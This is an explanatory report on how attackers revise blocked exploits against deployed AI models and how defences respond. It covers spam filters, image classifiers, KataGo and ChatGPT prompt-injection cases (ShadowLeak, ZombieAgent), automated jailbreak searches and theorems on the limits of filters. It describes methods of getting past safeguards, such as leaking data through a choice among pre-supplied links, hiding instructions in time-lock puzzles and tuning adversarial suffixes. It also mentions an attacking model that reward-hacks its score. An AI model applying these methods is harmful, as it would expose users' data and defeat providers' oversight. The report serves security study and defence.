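# How attackers revive blocked exploits against deployed AI models, and how defences respond

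## Background: exploits, fixes and attackers who adapt

A deployed AI model is one that a company or other organisation (the provider) runs for other people to use, usually through a chat page or a programming interface. Providers forbid some uses, such as getting help with building weapons or breaking into computers, and add safeguards to enforce the ban. An exploit is an input, or a sequence of inputs, that makes the model do what the safeguards are meant to prevent. After the provider discovers and blocks an exploit, the attacker can alter it and try again. A variant is an altered version of an exploit that pursues the same goal. The exposure window is the time from when a variant first works until the provider blocks it.

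Attackers and defenders were answering each other's exploits and fixes before language models existed. Spammers and the builders of spam filters were already doing this in the early 2000s, and image recognition researchers did the same in the following decade.

### The safeguards around a deployed model

Hosted chatbots have several layers of protection. First, the developer trains the model on examples of refusing forbidden requests, which shapes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Many providers also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before the user's message.

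Safety classifiers are separate models, often much smaller than the main model, that score text for harmfulness and block it when the score passes a threshold. One may check the request before the main model answers, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. Access rules, such as identity checks and hourly request limits, determine who can use which functions and how often. Monitoring happens afterwards, when the provider's staff and software search stored conversations for misuse, close accounts and collect examples for the next fix.

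A provider can put a fix in any of these layers, and the choice affects how quickly the fix can be made and how many attacks it stops. Blocking one phrase takes minutes but stops little else. Retraining the main model takes far longer and may stop more. Every layer also produces false positives, which are harmless requests or users that it flags or blocks. A provider who lowers a classifier's threshold to catch more attacks will also get more false positives.

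None of these layers is guaranteed to stop an attack. The American standards agency NIST (2025) notes that commonly used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs that much of modern cryptography relies on. Developers adopt most protections because they appear to work, and a new attack technique may defeat them.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack parameters

Two kinds of exploit recur in the literature, and they differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its provider's rules. Suppose a school's homework assistant is told never to give final answers, and a pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud. If the play contains the answers, the pupil has jailbroken the assistant. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of forbidden requests rather than just one.

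In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads on the user's behalf. A user might ask an assistant to summarise the reviews of a restaurant, and one review might include a line telling any AI system to call the place the best in town. If the summary calls it that, the injection has worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that jailbreaks usually aim at content harmful to the public, while injections harm particular users, for example by sending out their private data or deleting their files.

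Whatever the attacker can change between attempts counts as an attack parameter:

- the wording of the request, including its language and any story around it;
- the encoding, that is, the form in which the text is written down;
- the order of steps, such as a request split over several messages;
- the number of retries, since a model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same input;
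- the weights of a second model that the attacker trains to write attacks.

### Degrees of access

The more an attacker learns from each attempt, the better they can choose the next change. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three settings. With full access to the weights (the white-box setting), the attacker can inspect the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. With access to output scores, the attacker can only send inputs, but receives the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs and can judge how close a failed attempt came to working. With text-only access, the attacker sees only the finished answer.

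Users of a hosted model normally have text-only access. Some programming interfaces also return probabilities, which gives users the second degree of access. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has the first degree. NIST uses slightly different terms. Its black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and perhaps the ability to query it, while its grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

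### Static and adaptive attacks, and how to count success

A static attack is finalised before the defence exists and does not change in response to it. Running a list of last year's jailbreaks against this year's model is a static test. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the stricter definition that researchers still use: the attacker builds the attack after the defence is completely specified, exploits knowledge of it, and is restricted only by the threat model, which states the conditions under which the defenders claim it works. If the defenders then modify the defence, the test starts over with an attacker who knows the new version.

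The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a test makes 50 attempts at each of 100 forbidden tasks, and 150 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread across 40 tasks. The success rate is then 3% per attempt and 40% per task. A reader who sees only the 3% figure will think the model much safer than a reader who sees only the 40% figure.

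The query budget is the number of attempts an attacker can make against the target, here 50 per task. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 2%, this is about 64% after 50 attempts and 98% after 200. Real attempts are not independent. Some tasks fail on every retry, so the formula overstates the attacker's chances, but an attacker who learns from failures can do better than it predicts.

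Reporting only the best of several attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose attack A fools an image classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and attack B fools it on images 31 to 70. Either attack alone leaves the classifier right on 60 images, but an attacker who can pick the better attack for each image leaves it right on only 30. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this lower figure.

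### Spam filters, 2004–2005

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the first formal treatment of the problem, using email spam as its example. It described how spammers defeated filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, then moved on to new tricks once the filters caught these. Engineers kept up by rebuilding their filters by hand. Methods for data that drift over time did not solve the problem, because they do not account for changes that depend on the classifier itself.

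Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's designer. Their filter, a naive Bayes classifier, weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and blocks a message whose total exceeds a threshold. To get through, the spammer must close the gap between the total and the threshold. Each possible change i to the message has a cost W_i and lowers the total by D_i. The spammer's best move is the set of changes with the smallest summed cost whose summed D_i is at least the gap, and it is worthwhile only if that cost is below the gain from getting through. A message that arrives but no longer sells the product is worthless to the spammer. The designer can compute the spammer's best move in advance and adjust the filter to it. The adjusted filter greatly outperformed an ordinary one in the experiments,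 but they assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter completely.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers rarely have such knowledge. They asked what a spammer can learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks, which is roughly the position of someone with text-only access to a chatbot. They tested a general-purpose algorithm against two common types of filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The disguises it found usually took at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. But with a dictionary of 23,000 words, it needed a median of 261,000 test messages for a naive Bayes filter and 119,000 for a maximum entropy filter.

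A simpler attack needed far fewer. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for words that make a message seem legitimate. Their method starts from a message that the filter barely blocks and adds one dictionary word at a time. A word counts as good if adding it gets the message through. A longer version of the search also ranks the good words by strength. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

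| Attack | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guess from public word lists | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Feedback made the attack much easier, and the attack weakened the maximum entropy filter more than naive Bayes. Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter had missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, with false positives set at 10% for both. But it relied on a number of words with very large weights, which a spammer could find by sending test messages.

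Lowd and Meek considered several defences, including filters that give deliberately inconsistent answers, and found only frequent retraining effective. The strongest word lists had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attacks, both filters again blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the experiment was preliminary, and Lowd and Meek describe no new search for words that would get past the retrained filters. They assumed, and said they hoped, that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

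### Image classifiers, 2018–2022

Research on image recognition was a harder test because attackers in these studies usually had full access to the model's weights. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a classifier to mislabel it. The standard way to make one is to follow the gradient, repeatedly changing every pixel a little in the direction that increases the classifier's error while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

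Many defences therefore deprive attackers of a usable gradient, whether or not their designers intend this. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as secure against attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

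One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. The encoding changes in steps, so it has no useful slope for a gradient search to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the real encoding but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. The defence's designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack for the encoding alone; the new attack reduced it to zero. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over random draws cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

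The two remaining defences used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Their claims held up but were modest. The stronger defence kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images.

Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. One is that attacks that don't use the gradient do better than attacks that do. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a gradient can be spoiled without any of the five signs appearing, a possibility Athalye and colleagues had warned about.

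By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to get past 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way. Many of the original evaluators had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and aimed to show that accuracy fell below the published claims, not that it always fell to zero. Even so, the result makes it hard to take a developer's own adaptive test at face value, and Nasr and colleagues have since broken 12 language model defences in a similar way.

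### Kerckhoffs's principle

These studies share an assumption from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows how the system works, as long as the key is secret. For AI models, the principle means that evaluators should assume the attacker knows the design of the defence. Designs leak, former employees know them, and attackers can infer a good deal about them from the model's responses.

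The principle still allows some secrecy. Athalye and colleagues accept that a provider may withhold details such as the weights, but hold that a convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. Some published tests assume a less informed attacker. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) proposes an image defence that keeps learning from new attacks, and tests it against attackers who know the classifier's architecture and training data but are unaware of the defence. Good results under that assumption do not show how well the defence works once attackers know about it.

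One difficulty in applying the principle to a hosted model is that a safety classifier or a trained refusal has no obvious equivalent to a cipher's key, the secret part that its owner can quickly replace. Keeping the details of a defence secret can still help. One of the image defences in the 2018 study rebuilt each picture from patches of clean images, and its designers told Athalye and colleagues that it might hold up better against an attacker who did not know the exact process.

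Researchers also disagree over how much the attacker's effort should count. Athalye and colleagues hold that a defence adds no robustness if it only raises the time to produce an adversarial example from one second to ten, and Nasr and colleagues take the same view of a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of commodity graphics processors. That is the right standard for judging whether a defence is sound in principle, but providers of a running service also have reason to care how much effort an attack takes. Lowd and Meek judged 100,000 test messages a reasonable number to send to get 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 may be too many when the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. A hosted model's provider also receives every query the attacker makes and can close the account that sends them.

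## Why a small change can undo a fix

A fix usually blocks only some of the inputs that exploit a weakness, and attackers can still use the rest. Any inputs the fix blocks that don't exploit the weakness are false positives.

A fix can block harmless requests and still fail to stop the exploit. Suppose a pupil jailbreaks a homework assistant by asking for the answers as a play, and the provider then blocks all requests for plays. A classmate with drama homework gets no help, while the first pupil asks for a radio script and gets the answers again.

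Wording alone can make W enormous. If a request has 20 words and each word has three interchangeable versions, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to write it. A provider that blocked a million of them would cover about 0.03%. Real safeguards do better because a classifier trained on examples also blocks similar inputs.

How easily an attacker can find an exploit that still works matters more than how many remain. If a share q of the attacker's altered versions get past the fix and still do their job, and attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. A fix that leaves 1% of those versions working therefore holds for about 100 attempts, and attackers who automate the search can make many more.

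The second condition is that the altered version still works. This is easier for attackers on language models to meet than it was for spammers, because a model can recover the same request from very different wordings.

### Fixing the form or the cause

Some fixes detect the form of an exploit, such as a phrase, an encoding or an order of steps, which enlarges B but leaves W unchanged. Other fixes shrink W by removing something that every exploit of the weakness needs. For example, the school could take the answer sheet out of the assistant's instructions, and then no story would get the pupil a copy of it. But if the model can solve the problems without the sheet, a story could still get the pupil the answers.

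Many fixes fall somewhere between the two. To judge one, it helps to ask whether the attack can work without the property the fix checks for, just as a pupil can easily avoid the word "play".

A prompt injection that steals data needs at least a source and a sink, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The source is a way to influence the model, such as an email that it will read. The sink is a capability that an attacker could misuse, such as opening a link. An attacker can use the source to reach the sink because models struggle to tell a user's command from an instruction buried in a document, which eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026) identifies as the underlying problem.

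No provider has a filter that removes this weakness. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's safety training makes the model refuse the injected instruction in most of the cases the company knows of. But it says filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also tries to limit what a successful injection can do.

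### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two attacks on ChatGPT in 2025 show how a fix can fail when it checks for a property that the attacker can drop. The security company Radware found both. It sells protection against such attacks and used both reports to recruit testers for a new product, so it had an interest in making the flaws look serious. Most of the details below come from Radware's own account, which describes demonstrations rather than thefts from real users.

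Radware's *ShadowLeak* (18 September 2025) describes a prompt injection by email. The victim had connected ChatGPT to a mailbox and allowed it to browse the web. When the victim asked for a summary of the day's messages, the model also read instructions the attacker had hidden in one of them. It then added private details from the mailbox to a web address and opened that address, which sent the details to the site's owner. The victim did not click on anything. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer had no traffic of its own to inspect.

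A simple version of the instruction worked about half the time, and Radware's researchers raised the rate considerably by rewording it to sound urgent and official. They contrast this freedom to reword with older attacks on databases, which must follow a programming language's strict grammar and therefore fall into a limited number of recognisable patterns.

OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware published. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a new rule let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it found them, and ChatGPT refused to add anything to them even when told to. The rule blocked every exploit in which the model writes private data into an address.

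In ZombieAgent, the attacker supplied a set of complete addresses in advance, and the model revealed private information through its choice of which ones to open. Choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits to a recipient who knows what each option stands for, so a series of choices can convey a whole text. OpenAI's rule didn't prevent this because it checked only whether the model had altered an address.

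Radware reported the variant on 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing the first attack. Three days later it sent an improved version with a claimed success rate of 100%. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the report, reproduced the attack on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The variant already worked when Radware first reported it, so the exposure window was at least 81 days.

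Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that its author had already described the same principle in 2023. If so, the ShadowLeak fix left open a route that had been public for about two years.

ZombieAgent also got past a restriction on ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps notes from one conversation to the next. An attacker who can write to this memory can influence every later conversation. OpenAI had barred the model from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as a mailbox, but Radware found that the model could still use memory first and then the mailbox.

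Radware does not say what OpenAI changed in December. The most likely candidate is a check that OpenAI described six weeks later in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations. An agent may load an address automatically only if that exact address is already in the crawler's index. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before loading it. The post does not mention ZombieAgent, and Embrace The Red dates a round of new link checks to about August 2025, so the connection with the December fix is an inference.

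The index check is a better fix than a ban on altering addresses because it more directly targets what the attack needs. An address that the model has just built to include someone's private data will not be in the index, and a list of addresses that an attacker has made up for the attack normally won't be either. OpenAI also considered allowing only well-known sites but judged this insufficient, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's.

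Embrace The Red notes that an agent's choice among addresses already in the index can still leak small amounts of information. OpenAI claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself, and says the check does not make web page content trustworthy.

An attacker may also find a different way to get data out. In 2026 researchers extracted private chats from ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with stricter security. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces the flaw to the feature that previews web pages inside a chat. In *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*, the Korean reporter 송 (2026) traces it to the handling of pop-up windows, and says that the security company Check Point found it and OpenAI patched it on 18 September 2026.

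### KataGo, an attacker that changes its own weights

In the ChatGPT cases, people thought of the variants. In experiments on the board game Go, a program found them through training, and the attack parameters were the weights of its neural network. Go should favour the defender because the best programs play far better than any human, each turn allows only a limited number of legal moves, and the game is entirely about dealing with an opponent.

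KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacking program, the adversary, that learns by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the network's weights. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo's 2022 network, although amateurs beat it.

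The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is and loses it. One of the researchers learned to carry out this cyclic attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs with it. The danger is easy to explain to a novice.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including one that KataGo's developers had introduced themselves. From December 2022, the developers started some of the program's training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%, but further training against the defended program raised it to 92%, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence.

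Tseng and colleagues next alternated defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary but lost to the one trained against it.

The remaining defence used a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the program still lost to cyclic attacks.

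| Defended network | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's or the transformer's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Original | 97% | 4,096 |
| Trained on known positions, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% | 4,096 |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | The previous one, trained further | 65% | 4,096 |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | New, with a different strategy | 91% | 512 |
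| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, trained further | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New, trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer | Original | 2.5% | 512 |
| Transformer | Original, trained further | 78% | 65,536 |

The May 2024 result followed a patch and a new variant of the attack. In February 2024, KataGo's developer had expanded the training data with positions from the two adversaries that beat the December network, but another round of training still produced an adversary that won more than half its games.

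Most of the reliable new attacks were versions of the old one, with changes to the size and place of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to humans and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to defend against, but KataGo's training did not carry over smoothly from one version to the next. The program had learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning the general rule that any amateur can pick up. The cause has been hard to find. The transformer experiment ruled out the convolutional design, and Tseng and colleagues think the fault probably lies in self-play, the practice of training a program only against copies of itself.

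The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where it stopped improving. Over the nine rounds, training new adversaries also took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The attacker's advantage is that the defender must block every variant.

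These results are from 2024 and describe the networks of that time. The adversaries could also train against a copy that never changed and was always available to play, which the provider of a hosted model does not have to allow.

### Can a filter cover the whole set?

Two groups of theorists have each concluded that, under certain assumptions, no filter could make B include all of W. Those assumptions greatly affect what a provider should conclude from the results.

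Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that judges a model's answer by its meaning. They assume that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded if the user can decode it, that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the filter does not know which code the user has in mind.

Suppose the provider permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text a and any forbidden text b, some reversible code turns b into a. The user may know this code, so a may be an encoded version of b, and the filter has to forbid a as well. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so a filter consistent with its own rule must forbid everything or permit everything.

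A filter could instead inspect the request, in which the user has to describe the code. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem (1953) to this case. The theorem states that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard on real machines too.

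A third argument, which does not depend on meaning, is that a user who knows how the parts of a harmful whole fit together can ask for each part in a separate conversation, where it looks harmless. A filter that judges one text at a time cannot detect the whole. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough to leak forbidden information, because each choice between them conveys one bit of it. ZombieAgent used the same principle with web addresses instead of answers.

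How much of this applies to a real model depends on the assumptions. Models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, though fewer when they have tools that run programs. Asking for harmless parts helps only a user who already knows how to assemble them. For example, a user who gets single letters from a model must already know the text they spell. Glukhov and colleagues also leave out filters that examine the model's internal states. Their strict result on answers does not cover filters that read the request and the answer together.

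Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that a filter has to use less computation than the model it protects. Otherwise, they argue, the provider might as well use the filter in place of the model. Their main theorem covers filters that read requests, run significantly faster than the model and have no access to the model's weights when in use. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there exist a model and a source of harmful requests such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones.

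The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The best-known version starts from a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes:

r^(2^t) mod n

The person who made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut to the answer. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to carry out the t squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. If t is too large for the filter but not for the model, the model can open the message and the filter cannot. Ball and colleagues show how to hide the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. Generating text involves many random choices between words, and because the puzzle looks random, it can determine those choices. A model with access to the method can recover the puzzle from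 the text, solve it and follow the instruction inside.

No developer would build that model on purpose, and Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived. But they argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real losses before, citing the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The precedent is a reason for caution, but the theorem is still about some possible model, not the models that companies run today.

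The paper also shows that, for at least one model and standard of harm, no efficient filter that reads the model's answers can pick out the harmful ones, even if the filter is allowed more computation than the model. The result concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan whose bad effects appear only when a company carries it out. Ball and colleagues accept that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise from the answer.

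These theorems concern guarantees, so a filter can stop 99% of the variants that attackers actually try without contradicting any of them. By the simple formula above, such a filter raises the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack a hundredfold. The theorems leave other options open too. A provider can restrict the model to a list of answers approved in advance, which is safe if someone has checked how the answers combine, but makes the model little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues recommend the usual tools of computer security, such as monitoring users and controlling which of them can reach which data and functions. Ball and colleagues conclude instead that judgment about harm has to be built into the model. Their main theorem does not rule out a filter that has access to the model's weights or uses as much computation as the model, but a provider who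 builds one has to make sure that the filter is safe too.

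## How attackers search for a variant that works

Guessing blindly is slow because a good filter misses few variants. Attackers can often search faster, since a failed attempt may help them choose the next one. How much it helps depends on what the target returns.

Nasr and colleagues describe many of these searches as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each one by the target's response, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the candidates. A pupil can run this loop by hand. If a radio script gets two answers out of the homework assistant and a poem gets none, the pupil tries other kinds of script.

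The table compares four forms of the loop. The budget for gradients comes from an attack published in 2023, and the other budgets come from experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

| Form | Access | Feedback | Budget | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Weights of the target or of a similar model | Estimated effect of changing each token | 256,000 evaluations for one short string | Text changes in jumps, so the estimates are rough |
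| Reinforcement learning | Queries, and in these experiments often output probabilities too | A number for each attempt | 32 sessions of 5 attempts per task | The attacking model learns to exploit errors in the score |
| Evolutionary search | Queries with text answers | The answer, plus a grade from another model | At most 800 queries per task | Progress mostly stops after 100 to 200 queries, and runs differ widely |
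| Human trial and error | Queries with text answers | Anything a person can read in the response | More than 500 participants, 20,000 dollars in prizes | People are slow and expensive, and their skill varies |

### Gradients

Gradient attacks work well on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of replacement tokens.

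Their attack adds a short string of tokens to a forbidden request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to open its answer by agreeing. A model that has begun that way tends to carry on and answer the request. The search tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the whole input, y is the agreeing opening, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y after reading x. The loss approaches zero as this probability approaches 1. At each step, the program uses the gradient to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would lower the loss. It then runs the model on a sample of those replacements, measures the exact loss for each, and keeps the one with the lowest.

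The attack takes a lot of computation because of the exact measurements. It ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 evaluations to tune 20 tokens. The attacker runs this search on an open model, on their own computers, and sends only the finished string to the hosted model. The hosted model's provider therefore never receives the search queries, which it would probably notice if they all came from one account.

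A string tuned on open models may not work on a hosted one. Zou and colleagues tuned strings on open models and tried them on hosted models with 388 forbidden requests. At least one string worked for 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5 but for only 2.1% of those to Claude 2, possibly because the main open model in the search was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled GPT-3.5 more than Claude. Success on the hosted models rose during the first half of a search and then fell, apparently because the string had begun to fit peculiarities of the open models.

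Two years later, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They used them against only one of 12 defences, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

### Letting a model write the candidates

In the reinforcement learning form, a second language model writes the attacks. It sends a candidate to the target, receives the response and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. After a batch of sessions, a training program adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it writes more attacks like those that scored well. Training also adjusted the weights of the adversary that beat KataGo, which produced board moves instead of text.

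Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacking model the methods section of each defence's paper, following Kerckhoffs's principle. The model's early candidates against one defence all failed and received uniformly low scores. Midway through training, it found a few strings that partly succeeded and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. A provider who saw only the early attempts would have thought the defence was working.

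Evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and does not change the model's weights. At each step, the program picks some high-scoring attempts and some random ones, and a language model writes altered versions of them. The program scores these versions and adds the best to the pool. It reserves places for candidates of different lengths and kinds so that variants of one early success do not fill the pool.

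On the tasks where it succeeded, this search took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. An ordinary user can easily send that many, and the attacker needs no copy of the target's weights.

The score is the weak point of both methods. If it shows only whether an attempt worked, the program cannot rank failed attempts, and the search becomes random. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 and passed the target's full response back to the model that wrote the candidates.

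A finer score can also be wrong. In one test, the attacker had to make the target output a certain phrase. The attacking model raised its score by repeating the phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. This revealed nothing about the defence. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. For that reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

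### Why people still often beat programs

The same study compared an evolutionary search program with human contestants on 29 prompt injection scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. As a group, the contestants also needed fewer queries than the program to reach a given success rate.

The comparison gave the people an advantage, because up to about 500 contestants attacked each scenario while the program had one run. The program's results varied so much between runs that several attempts would probably have helped it. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the program, and the program beat the other two. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence about crowds than about individuals.

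People can reword a request completely while keeping its meaning. This gives them an advantage over the gradient attack of 2023, which left the request unchanged and searched only for a string to add after it. When that attack failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, and nearly all of them then worked. The program could not have found those variants however long it ran.

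People can also read a refusal and guess what caused it, which a program that receives only a number cannot do. Nasr and colleagues compare attacking models with ordinary computer security, where experts use automated tools but find most new attacks themselves. In that field, programs do better than people when the task is a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Attacking an image classifier turned out to be a simple search, but attacking a language model has so far been less like one.

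Programs that use a language model to write attacks may narrow the gap with human attackers as the models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attacking models that scored higher on the social science questions of a standard knowledge test also tended to succeed more often, which may mean that skill at persuasion matters. If the trend holds, a deployed model becomes easier to attack as attackers get stronger models, even without new techniques. The comparison with people dates from October 2025 and used that year's models, so the 69% may already be too low for a program built today.

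### How feedback sets the speed

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses information theory to measure how much an attacker learns from each reply. T is whatever the attacker wants to find out, and Z is the observable reply. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. It is zero if the reply is independent of T.

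Their main theorem states that an attacker who accepts a chance ε of failure needs at least this many queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

The formula does not hold in general. Suppose T is the result of a fair coin toss and the reply reveals it. One query is then enough, but because the reply leaks one bit, the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for ε = 0.001. The last step of the proof does not follow from the one before it.

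Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version for K equally likely possibilities, which rests on a standard result called Fano's inequality:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

Identifying one possibility among K takes about log₂ K bits, and N replies that leak at most I bits each supply at most N × I bits. For K = 2,048, log₂ K is 11, so the numerator is 10 bits if ε is small enough to ignore. The attacker then needs at least 10 queries if each reply leaks 1 bit, at least 100 at 0.1 bits, and at least 1,000 at 0.01 bits.

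This version holds only if no reply leaks more than I, even late in the search, when the attacker already knows a lot and can ask sharper questions. The formula is a rough guide for jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker can use any variant that works, and the more of them there are, the less the jailbreaker has to learn. It fits better when the attacker has to identify one particular text, such as a hidden system prompt.

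A bare yes or no is poor feedback for an attacker when few variants work. Such a reply carries a full bit of information only if both answers are equally likely. If only one of 2,048 candidates works, the first one an attacker tests will almost certainly fail, and the reply carries about 0.006 bits on average.

Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries attackers needed to extract a hidden system prompt, jailbreak a model, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen.

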